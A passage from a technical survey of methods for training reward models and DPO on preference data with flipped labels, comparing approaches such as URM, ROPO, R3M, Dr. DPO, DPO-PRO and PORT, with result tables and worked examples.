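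Wang, Liu and colleagues tested each reward model by having it pick one of 20 answers that a language model wrote to each prompt. GPT-5 then compared the pick with the language model's default answer. The table gives the share of comparisons that the pick won. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary | Smoothed | Corrected | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
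| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 0% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 40% | 69.7% | 70.1% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 0% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 40% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 0% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 40% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 0% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
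| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 40% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 64.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 63.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 64.6% |

The URM loss beat the ordinary loss in every row, by 3 to 14 points with 40% of labels flipped and 0 to 10 points on the original labels. The fading pull is a more likely cause of these gains than the restored gap sizes, which can't explain them because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. The fading pull stops the model from memorizing labels that contradict what it has learned from the rest of the data. The corrected loss, which targets the same gaps without a fading pull, did worse than the ordinary loss in five of the ten rows.

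### Symmetric losses and ROPO

Nishimori and colleagues use losses that don't need a flip rate at all. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) equals the same constant K at every gap. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(s)), for which K = 1. If a share ε of the labels flip, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) · ℓ(s) + ε · ℓ(−s) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(s) + εK

Flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best scores stay the same.

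They prove that these scores put every pair of answers in the order most people prefer. By their earlier theorem, a language model that maximizes such scores under the usual KL penalty is better than the one it started from. The proof assumes unlimited data, some comparisons of every possible pair, and flips that don't depend on the content of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that this last assumption is often untrue of real data.

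In the earlier example with four answers, A was slightly better than B, but the shrunken gaps on three other pairs put B ahead. The ordinary loss would still rank B first if annotators also compared A with B occasionally, because a few near-even labels can't outweigh the other three pairs. A symmetric loss can avoid this error by ranking the answers A, B, D, C with large gaps, which agrees with the majority label on all four pairs.

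The drawback of the sigmoid loss is that the size of the reward gap between two answers no longer shows how strongly labelers prefer one of them. Whenever more than half the labels favor an answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference both lead to gaps without limit. This doesn't matter for best-of-N, which only needs to know which answer scores highest, but it deprives reinforcement learning of information about which improvements are worth the most.

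Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should score higher. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% for the ordinary loss and 85.6% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, the accuracies were 58.3% and 68.8%. The network made 100 passes over only 10,000 pairs, which encourages memorization and probably exaggerates the benefit.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how a loss with no lower bound performs. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − s, is symmetric but decreases linearly without limit as s grows, and the corrected loss approaches this shape as the flip rate nears 50%. On labels without added flips, the unhinged loss reached 77.7% accuracy, 12 points below the ordinary loss. With 40% of labels flipped, it was three points above the ordinary loss.

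The sigmoid loss brought smaller gains on language models, which were trained for one pass over the data. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate rose from 79.6% to 82.1% on HH-RLHF and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. Without added flips, it rose by 1.3 and 3.0 points, respectively. All methods used the same β, although the best value may differ between losses.

ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, combines the sigmoid loss, with weight w, and the ordinary loss, with weight 1 − w. A pair that the model ranks strongly against its label has a pull of about 1 − w, so contradictory labels keep some influence, but less than under the ordinary loss. The full method also filters suspect pairs and generates new answers. Nishimori and colleagues tested only the mixed loss. With 40% of labels flipped, it reached 81.2% on HH-RLHF and 58.4% on UltraFeedback, slightly below the sigmoid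 loss.

### R3M and the cap on each pair's pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own extra term δ, which can explain a surprising label without changing the scores, and charges a penalty for using it:

−log σ(s + δ) + λ|δ|

The best δ has a simple formula. Raising δ lowers the first part of the loss at the rate 1 − σ(s + δ) and raises the penalty at the rate λ. It pays to raise δ until the two rates are equal, which happens when s + δ = log(1/λ − 1). If the gap is already larger than that, δ stays at zero:

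δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − s, 0)

The pull on the scores is 1 − σ(s + δ). It equals λ whenever δ is above zero and is the ordinary pull otherwise, so

pull = min(1 − σ(s), λ)

The study-advice pair from HH-RLHF, whose label is almost certainly wrong, had an average gap of −5.86. With λ = 0.7, its δ would be 5.01, which would modestly reduce its pull from 0.997 to 0.7. The researchers chose λ from values between 0.65 and 0.85 when they trained on summaries.

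A cap of 0.7 hardly corrects the shrinkage either. It raises the fitted gap in the main example from 1.05 to only 1.12. A cap of about 0.285 would restore the true gap of 2.20, but at the same flip rate it would also raise the gap for a 60% preference from its true value of 0.41 to 1.24.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that if outliers are few enough, the learned scores are about as accurate as they would be with clean labels. But their theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. The ordinary pull never reaches 1, so every δ is zero and R3M is the same as ordinary training. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training can tolerate a few outliers, but it does not show whether the extra term helps.

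The experimental evidence for R3M is better. In tests that used reward models to train three simulated robots, with three kinds of label error at three levels each, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 cases. When labels were most random, R3M raised the four-legged Ant robot's performance from 53% to 66% of what it achieved with the true reward. Both methods did badly when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on the clearest pairs, with R3M reaching at most 26%.

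In the language experiments, they trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on human labels without adding flips. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, two independent win rates would have to differ by about 4.8 points to rule out chance, but both methods used the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, but these percentages depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of the flip rate.

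The table compares the pull of each loss, with ε = 0.2 where the loss needs a flip rate.

| Loss | Gap of −6 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Smoothed | 0.798 | 0.300 | −0.081 |
| Corrected | 1.331 | 0.833 | 0.453 |
| URM | 0.007 | 0.300 | 0.086 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Half ordinary, half sigmoid | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.112 |
| R3M with λ = 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.119 |

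The URM and sigmoid losses gave the most consistent gains on language models with uniform flips. They give almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking, which is risky because the model may be wrong. If most annotators are misled by confident false answers, the model learns to prefer those answers, and the few correct labels that could change its ranking then have almost no effect on training.

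### The cost of a wrong flip rate

Smoothing, the corrected loss and the URM loss all need a value for the flip rate ε. Researchers who add flips themselves know the rate, but other developers must estimate or tune it, and can use repeated judgements, Cleanlab or a small set of clean labels to do so. Pairwise accuracy, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used for tuning on HH-RLHF, is a weak guide because the flip rate mainly affects the size of the reward gaps, which accuracy does not measure.

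When a share q of the labels favors A, both the corrected loss and the URM loss fit the gap s that satisfies σ(s) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table applies this formula to the main example and to a weaker preference. The true flip rate stays at 20% while the assumed rate varies.

| Assumed flip rate | Smoothed gap, 90% prefer A | Corrected gap, 90% prefer A | Corrected gap, 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
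| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.39 | No limit | 0.62 |
| True gap | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.41 |

If the estimated flip rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. An estimate that is too high does more damage. In the main example, only 26% of the labels favor B, so assuming a flip rate of 26% or more means treating all of them as errors, and the reward gap then grows without limit.

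Wang, Liu and colleagues instead recommend setting the assumed rate high enough to cover any likely noise, because they prove that the URM loss still has the right solution when the rate is too high. But their proof assumes that everyone truly prefers the same answer, in which case an unlimited reward gap is correct. If 75% of people prefer A and no labels flip, assuming a flip rate of 20% increases the gap from 1.10 to 2.40. The order of the answers is still right, so their best-of-N tests would not reveal the problem. For reinforcement learning, an estimate at the low end of the plausible range is safer.

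Correcting every pair for the average flip rate works poorly if errors cluster, even when that average is correct. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the pairs are misleading, correcting for the 20% average makes the gap in the easier pairs grow without limit. In the misleading quarter, it widens the wrong answer's lead from 0.32 to 0.55. Using the right rate for each group would restore the true gap of 2.20 in both.

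### A separate flip rate for every pair

Pan and colleagues prove in *CleanRM* that the unbiased correction still works when flip rates differ by example and by direction, provided it uses the true rates and the rates for the two directions sum to less than one. The second condition excludes the misleading quarter, where the flip rate is 60% in each direction.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) learn the flip rates during training. They use the loss that corrects the model's prediction, but with a separate flip probability εₓ for each pair. A small logistic model computes εₓ from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their current reward scores, using the average and difference of each. They first warm up this flip model, then alternate between updating it and updating the language model.

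Pairs with εₓ below 0.5 have a weaker pull than usual, and a pair with εₓ = 0.5 has none. Above 0.5 the pull reverses, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. At a gap of 0, for example, a pair with εₓ = 0.8 has a pull of −0.3.

The labels alone can't separate the two models, because a mild preference without flips and a strong one with flips can fit equally well, as in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues prove that training finds the right flip rates if the preference probabilities are already correct, and vice versa. In practice neither is known at the start, so the method relies on the flip model being simple and on the language model learning true patterns before it memorizes errors.

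To test their method, the researchers simulated flips with another logistic model built on features from the same list, and flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. They gave the method only the length features, so that its flip model would not match the simulation exactly. The table shows results on UltraFeedback, with pairwise accuracy measured on clean test pairs and win rates against the starting model.

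| Model | Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Xu and colleagues | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
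| Mistral-7B | 20% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

The new method's accuracy did not fall on any of the three models when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, so the simulated errors must have followed a pattern that was largely recognizable from answer length. On HH_Golden, a version of the Anthropic data in which the chosen and rejected answers come from visibly different sources, its accuracy with 40% of labels flipped was 98.8%, compared with 58.6% for DPO. Human errors are unlikely to be this easy to recognize.

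The rows without added flips are a better guide to real data, because the only label errors are those already in UltraFeedback. In those rows, the method raised accuracy by nearly five points, but its answers won no more often than DPO's. On HH_Golden without added flips, the win rate rose only from 87.0% to 88.7%.

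## Down-weighting, relabelling or discarding suspect pairs

A preference pair has a high loss when the reward model ranks its two answers the opposite way from the label. The model should learn more from such a pair if the label is right and the pair is merely difficult, but should learn less from it, or learn the reverse preference, if the label is wrong. A method that treats pairs individually has to decide which case is more likely, and it can't do this from the loss alone.

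If three pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3, the model gives the labelled winner about a 90% chance in the first two and a 10% chance in the third. Weights proportional to exp(−loss) are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, so the third pair has little effect on training. With exp(+loss) instead, the weights are about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82, and the third pair dominates training.

Even a perfect reward model would leave some doubt about the third pair. Suppose exactly 10% of people prefer its labelled winner and 20% of labels flip. The chance that this label is a flip is

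(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If 5% of labels are flipped, a pair with the same loss has only a 32% chance of being flipped, so its label is probably a real minority preference.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well flipped labels can be detected when each pair has only one label. If a label has a 50% chance of being flipped and the true reward gap is s, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|s|)), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 10% at a gap of 2.20. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For 100,000 pairs that is 11.5, which is larger than even the average gap of 9.16 for the home-address pair from HH-RLHF.

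Real reward models do worse than this limit because they learn from the flipped labels too. *ROPO* (2024) reports that among the 20% of pairs with the highest DPO loss, only about 34% had flipped labels. Discarding that 20% would have removed about two correct labels for every flipped one. Ranking pairs by ROPO's own loss raised the share of flipped labels to 60%.

### Best-case and worst-case training

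Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one. If closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case gives each pair a weight proportional to

exp(L/τ)

where L is the pair's loss and τ is larger when the allowed distributions are closer to the data. The example above used τ = 1. This is sensible when the labels are right and some rare kind of prompt has a high loss, since training then concentrates on it. With flipped labels it concentrates on the errors. In the earlier case where every pair has a correct gap of 3 and 20% of labels are flipped, the flipped labels supply 83% of the total pull on the scores in ordinary training. Under worst-case weights with τ = 1, they supply 99%.

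The best-known robust variant of DPO does the opposite, although its description suggests otherwise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Their formula, however, picks the nearby distribution with the highest log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is minus the loss, so this is the best case, and the weights are proportional to exp(−L/τ). The resulting loss is

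−τ · log(average of exp(−L/τ))

The third pair in the example gets a weight of 0.006 at τ = 0.5 and 0.14 at τ = 2. As τ grows, all the weights become equal and Dr. DPO turns into ordinary DPO.

At τ = 1, exp(−L) equals σ(s), so Dr. DPO minimises −log(average of σ(s)). Over a whole dataset, this gives the same scores as minimising the average of 1 − σ(s), which is the sigmoid loss. Like that loss, Dr. DPO then resists uniform flips but loses information about how strong each preference is. In the example with gaps of 3, the flipped labels supply only 20% of the pull, which is their share of the data.

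*Learning Where It Matters* compared Dr. DPO with DPO on HH-RLHF with 0 to 40% of labels flipped at random, and found Dr. DPO one to four points more accurate. Dr. DPO was three points ahead even with no added flips, so its advantage does not come only from resisting them.

### DPO-PRO and the meaning of its noise level

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the worst case but restrict it to the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a probability q that answer A is preferred, from several votes or from an AI judge. It then moves q against the model's current ranking by

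√(ρ · q(1 − q))

where ρ sets how far the worst case may stray. If the model ranks A first, the target becomes q minus this amount, and if it ranks B first, q plus this amount (within the limits of 0 and 1).

In the central example, 74% of labels favour A after flips. With ρ = 0.1 the shift is 0.14, which lowers the target to 0.60 and the fitted gap to 0.41. Ordinary training gives a gap of 1.05, and the true gap is 2.20. At the same ρ, when q is between about 35% and 65%, the shift would carry the target past one half, so the fitted gap is exactly zero. DPO-PRO makes a model more cautious about contested pairs, which may be what a developer wants, but it further shrinks a gap that flips have already made too small.

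DPO-PRO also gives a label more weight when the model disagrees with it. With a soft label of q = 0.8, the target becomes 0.67 if the model agrees with the label and 0.93 if it doesn't. In the three-pair test, DPO-PRO treats the third pair as difficult rather than mislabelled. Most public datasets have a single hard label per pair, so q is 1, the shift is zero and the method is identical to DPO unless the developer softens the labels first.

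Kim and colleagues add noise by replacing q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). This is the formula for uniform flips, so α is the flip rate ε. Their "low" noise level of 0.3 flips 30% of labels, which is high compared with real data. Their "high" level of 0.6 flips most labels. An answer that 90% of people prefer would be preferred in only 42% of the noisy labels, so a model that fits them correctly would learn the opposite of the intended preference. A method can therefore look robust at this level simply because it learns less from the labels.

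In one test in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for deciding which mothers should get calls from a maternal health programme. Ordinary DPO won without added noise and lost at a flip rate of 30%, but this pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with a smaller language model. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4o-mini, with ρ = 0.1 for DPO-PRO.

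| Test | Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Health programme, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| Health programme, Phi-3 Mini | 0% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| Health programme, Phi-3 Mini | 30% | 13.8% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 Mini | 0% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 Mini | 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
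| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 Mini | 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0% |

The first two rows are hard to trust because DPO-PRO's win rate rose by 29 points when the researchers added noise to the labels. They suggest in the later paper that added noise can discourage overfitting and that the original labels were already noisy, but an unstable evaluation could produce the same increase. On UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO beat DPO only where most labels were reversed. These results give little reason to prefer DPO-PRO at the flip rates a developer is likely to encounter.

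### Letting ten reward models vote

A single reward model's loss on a pair depends partly on the order in which the model saw the data. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores across their ten reward models, and they call this average the pair's preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

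To check what preference strength measures, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero and 16.4% in the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. The researchers also ranked the training data by strength, split it into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. After the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest 20%, models trained on those pairs learned useful preferences.

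So the ensemble found real errors, or at least labels that GPT-4 would also reject. The cut-off matters because reversing the labels in the lowest group raises agreement with GPT-4 from 16% to 84%, while reversing pairs with a strength near zero gains nothing and may make correct labels wrong on close calls.

Ten models trained on the same labels also share every error that comes from a consistent bias in those labels. In the earlier dataset where a quarter of the pairs contain a fluent wrong answer, 58% of the labels in that quarter favour the wrong answer, so a reward model that fits the labels ranks it first. Suppose the developer reverses the 20% of labels that contradict the model most. Reversed labels in the easier pairs make up 11.5% of the dataset. The other 8.5% are in the misleading quarter, and all of them originally favoured the better answer. Reversing them cuts the better answer's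 share of the labels in that quarter from 42% to 8%, and the ten models would agree with one another both before and after the change.

### Two reward models that check each other

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep labels that fit its mistakes, and training on them strengthens those mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) try to break this loop with Collaborative Reward Modeling, a method that uses two reward models.

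1. Before each pass over the data, order the pairs from the largest reward gap to the smallest, so that both models start with easy pairs and improve at a similar rate.
2. In each batch, have the first model pick the pairs with the lowest loss, and update the second model on those pairs only.
3. Have the second model pick pairs for the first in the same way.
4. At the end, keep whichever model does better on held-out data.

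The table gives accuracy for Llama 3B reward models trained on HH-RLHF.

| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF test pairs, ordinary | HH-RLHF test pairs, two models | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

The gains are large, but they shrink as flips increase. If the method worked mainly by removing flipped labels, we would expect them to grow. HH-RLHF has errors of its own, which would explain some of the gain at 0% flips. The easy-to-hard ordering accounts for another two to three points on RewardBench. On Skywork-Reward, a more carefully curated dataset, the pattern is closer to what we would expect from removing flipped labels, with gains of 2.3 points at 0% and about 9 points at both higher rates.

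With 40% of labels flipped, a single model that filtered its own batches scored 67.6% on RewardBench. As Zhang, Jing and colleagues predicted, this was the worst of the variants they tried, though it still beat ordinary training. A second model helps because the two differ in which wrong labels they happen to memorise. It can't help with an error that both models learn from the data, and two copies of the same pretrained network are likely to learn many of the same errors.

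The developer must also decide how many pairs to drop. The researchers dropped 20% of each batch at flip rates of 0% and 20%, and 30% at a flip rate of 40%. At the 40% rate, even if every dropped pair were mislabelled, 14% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. For real data, they suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of pairs to estimate the noise.

Discarding suspect pairs also removes hard but correct ones. In an earlier step, Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted pairs by their loss over several passes and trained reward models on each kind. A language model trained with the low-loss half of the helpfulness data won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, compared with 32.0% and 25.0% for the full dataset. Pairs whose loss fluctuated most gave the worst results, 25.3% and 47.4%, and people also found the answers in many of these pairs hard to tell apart.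 These results support dropping such pairs when the goal is a better chatbot on average. But best-of-N often has to choose between answers of similar quality, and a reward model trained only on clear contrasts has had no examples of such choices.

### From trusted to reversed

Instead of choosing between keeping a pair and dropping it, Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability p, the modelled chance of seeing that label is

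w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

A weight w of 1 leaves the pair unchanged, a weight of ½ removes its influence and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Xu and colleagues use the same formula with a flip probability of 1 − w, which they predict from features such as answer length. Luo and colleagues need no such features. They penalise moving w away from 1, and the penalty stops growing once w is small enough.

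For the third pair in the opening example, p is 0.1. Reversing the label lowers its loss from 2.30 to 0.11. This reduction of 2.2 equals the gap by which the model's prediction contradicts the label, so reversing the label gives a lower total loss than leaving it alone when the penalty for reversal is below 2.2. Pairs whose labels match the model's prediction, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. Gaps tend to grow during training, so the method divides them by a measure of their spread before setting the weights. Otherwise it would flag more and more pairs as the model became more confident.

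In the paper's language-model experiments, the win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose from 10 to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. Repairing flipped labels can at best match training on clean ones, so part of the gain must come from something else, such as weaker pressure to fit pairs where people really differ. The steady win rate may therefore not be due to label repair alone.

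*PLC-DPO* (2026), which blends the losses for a correct, a flipped and a tied label, shows a similar pattern. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it won 60.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, ROPO won 59.6%, and no other robust method exceeded 50.2%. Across all its tests, PLC-DPO won 60.5%.

### When errors follow answer length

*Learning Where It Matters* replaces the loss with a different signal, the stability of a pair's margin when the model changes slightly. Its method, geometric anchoring, takes each batch of pairs and finds the small change to the model's parameters that most reduces the batch's average margin. It applies the change, records how far each pair's margin falls, and undoes it. If Γ is the fall, the pair's weight is proportional to

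σ(γ − βΓ)

where β and γ are settings. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a pair whose margin doesn't move gets 0.62 and one whose margin falls by 0.3 gets 0.08. A pair can have a high loss and still keep its weight, provided its margin is stable, so this signal at least has the potential to separate difficult pairs from mislabelled ones.

In practice, the weights only weakly separate flipped pairs from clean ones. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. On average, flipped pairs got 16.9% less weight than clean ones. That lowers their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%, which seems too little to explain the method's gains by itself.

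The researchers also flipped labels according to answer length, so that the errors taught the model to prefer shorter answers. The table shows accuracy for Pythia-2.8B trained on HH-RLHF.

| Labels flipped | Random: DPO | Random: Dr. DPO | Random: anchoring | By length: DPO | By length: Dr. DPO | By length: anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
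| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

When label flips depended on answer length, Dr. DPO did well at a 10% flip rate but fell below both DPO and chance accuracy at higher rates. This is probably because length is an easy pattern to learn. Once the model prefers short answers, correct labels favouring longer ones have a high loss, so Dr. DPO reduces their weight. The down-weighting that removes random errors then preserves this systematic one. Geometric anchoring declined more gradually but had no advantage over DPO at 40%. DPO was less accurate at 10% than at 20% or 30%, so small differences in this part of the table may be random variation.

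The method's extra calculation roughly doubles the time each training step takes. With 20% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, the method only narrowly beat Dr. DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, scoring 27.8% to 27.4% after correction for answer length. Without that correction, it scored 29.9% to Dr. DPO's 23.3%.

### Limiting what the reward model can learn

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, don't try to identify suspect pairs at all. They make it harder for a reward model to use the patterns that bad labels teach. The score of an answer becomes a sum of products:

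r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly a feature is present in this answer, and each Φ is that feature's value, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training adds a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. For example, if an answer has a θ of 2 for relevance and 3 for length, and the corresponding Φs are 1.5 and 0, its score is 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0 = 3, so its length adds nothing. Every θ and Φ is uncertain, so training uses random draws from their estimated distributions, which also makes the model less likely to fit a single label too closely.

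With 40,000 training pairs and the small model Gemma 2B, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. With 40% of labels flipped, the largest gain over an ordinary reward model on any benchmark was 16.7%, and the model performed about as well as an ordinary one trained with 10 to 20% of labels flipped. With only 1,000 pairs, it also matched the RewardBench score that the ordinary model reached with 20,000. Flipped labels reduce the information in a dataset much as a smaller sample does, so a method that prevents overfitting should help in both cases. The gains were smaller with a better base model and more data. Gemma 2 2B, trained on 400,000 pairs, improved from 77.5% to 79.5% on RewardBench.

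The correlation between score and length also fell, from 0.49 to 0.12, on a set of hard test pairs whose rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. This is encouraging evidence that the model relies less on length, but the formula doesn't distinguish shortcuts from real preferences. It removes features that contribute little to predicting the labels. If most annotators reward a confident tone, tone predicts the labels well, and the model will probably keep using it.

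### Weighting tokens instead of pairs

All of these methods treat an answer as a unit, although it may contain one wrong fact among many sound sentences. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights to tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In one example, one answer begins by giving Australia's capital as Canberra and the other as Sydney, "as it is the largest city". If the label is flipped to prefer the Sydney answer, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in it, including those unrelated to the error.

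PORT applies to DPO, where an answer's score is a sum over its tokens. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them. At each position, it compares the rank of the rejected answer's token, F_rejected, with that of the chosen answer's token, F_chosen, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is

γ · exp(−ρ · (F_rejected − F_chosen))

Tokens get less weight where the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer's wording than to the chosen answer's. With the paper's settings of γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, weights stay between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token gets more weight than in DPO. Multiplying all the weights by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β by 50%, and beyond that shared factor the weights vary fairly little between tokens.

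The ranks are a proxy for the flip probability multiplied by the size of the token's gradient, which is recommended on theoretical grounds but takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the ranks and this quantity, so the ranks explain about a fifth of its variation. The comparison also matches the tenth token of one answer with the tenth token of the other, even if they play different roles.

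The results are nevertheless good. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama 2 7B trained with PORT scored 3.82 on a gold reward model, against 2.66 for DPO, 3.39 for Dr. DPO and 3.68 for SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. For Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS were about equal. On HH-RLHF, PORT's share of safe answers fell from 56% to 53% as the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, while DPO's fell from 45% to 38%. When errors were mostly in close pairs, PORT's share was 49% and Dr. DPO's was 44%. These comparisons include no results without added flips, so it isn't clear how much of PORT's lead depends on noise.

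They list Winsorized DPO among the methods that work on whole answers, but their main comparisons include no result for it. Winsorizing, an old statistical technique, replaces values beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. Applied directly to the three losses at the start, with a cut-off of 1, it would turn 2.3 into 1. Because a constant has no slope, the third pair would stop affecting training, as if the developer had discarded it. Applied to each pair's pull instead, it would work like the cap in R3M and leave the pair some influence. Both versions limit the damage from an extreme error, but they also limit what the model can learn from an extreme label that is correct.

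The theory behind PORT also helps determine when to start down-weighting. If flips are uniform, down-weighting high-gradient pairs helps only when the flip rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer in correctly labelled pairs. That probability is one half at the start of training, so down-weighting then removes more signal than noise. At a flip rate of 20%, it starts to help once typical reward gaps pass about 1.39. If labels vary only as much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, reweighting never helps. Luo and colleagues follow the order this implies, fitting ordinary DPO first and adjusting the weights afterwards. The first fit can't run too long, however, because a model that has memorised a flipped label gives it a low loss, and the pair no longer looks suspect.

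## Setting target margins by optimal transport

Reweighting changes how much each pair counts. A developer can also treat pairs differently by changing how far apart the model must score the two answers, which means subtracting a target margin, μ, from the reward gap inside the loss:

L = log(1 + exp(−(s − μ)))

With a target margin μ, the size of a pair's gradient with respect to its score gap s becomes 1 − σ(s − μ). Setting μ = 1 raises it from 0.50 to 0.73 at a gap of 0, and from 0.12 to 0.27 at a gap of 2. The model therefore keeps separating answers that it already ranks correctly.

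The margin also changes the gap that training settles on. If a share q of the labels favours A and every label has the same margin, the loss is lowest where

q · σ(μ − s) = (1 − q) · σ(μ + s)

In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer A and flips leave A with 74% of the labels, a margin of 1 raises the fitted gap from 1.05 to 1.71. This is closer to the true gap of 2.20, but only by accident, because the same margin would inflate the gap from 2.20 to 3.10 if there were no flips.

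### Margins from human ratings

Meta used target margins for the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and clearer preferences got larger margins. The researchers tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings) and larger ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows accuracy on test pairs by rating.

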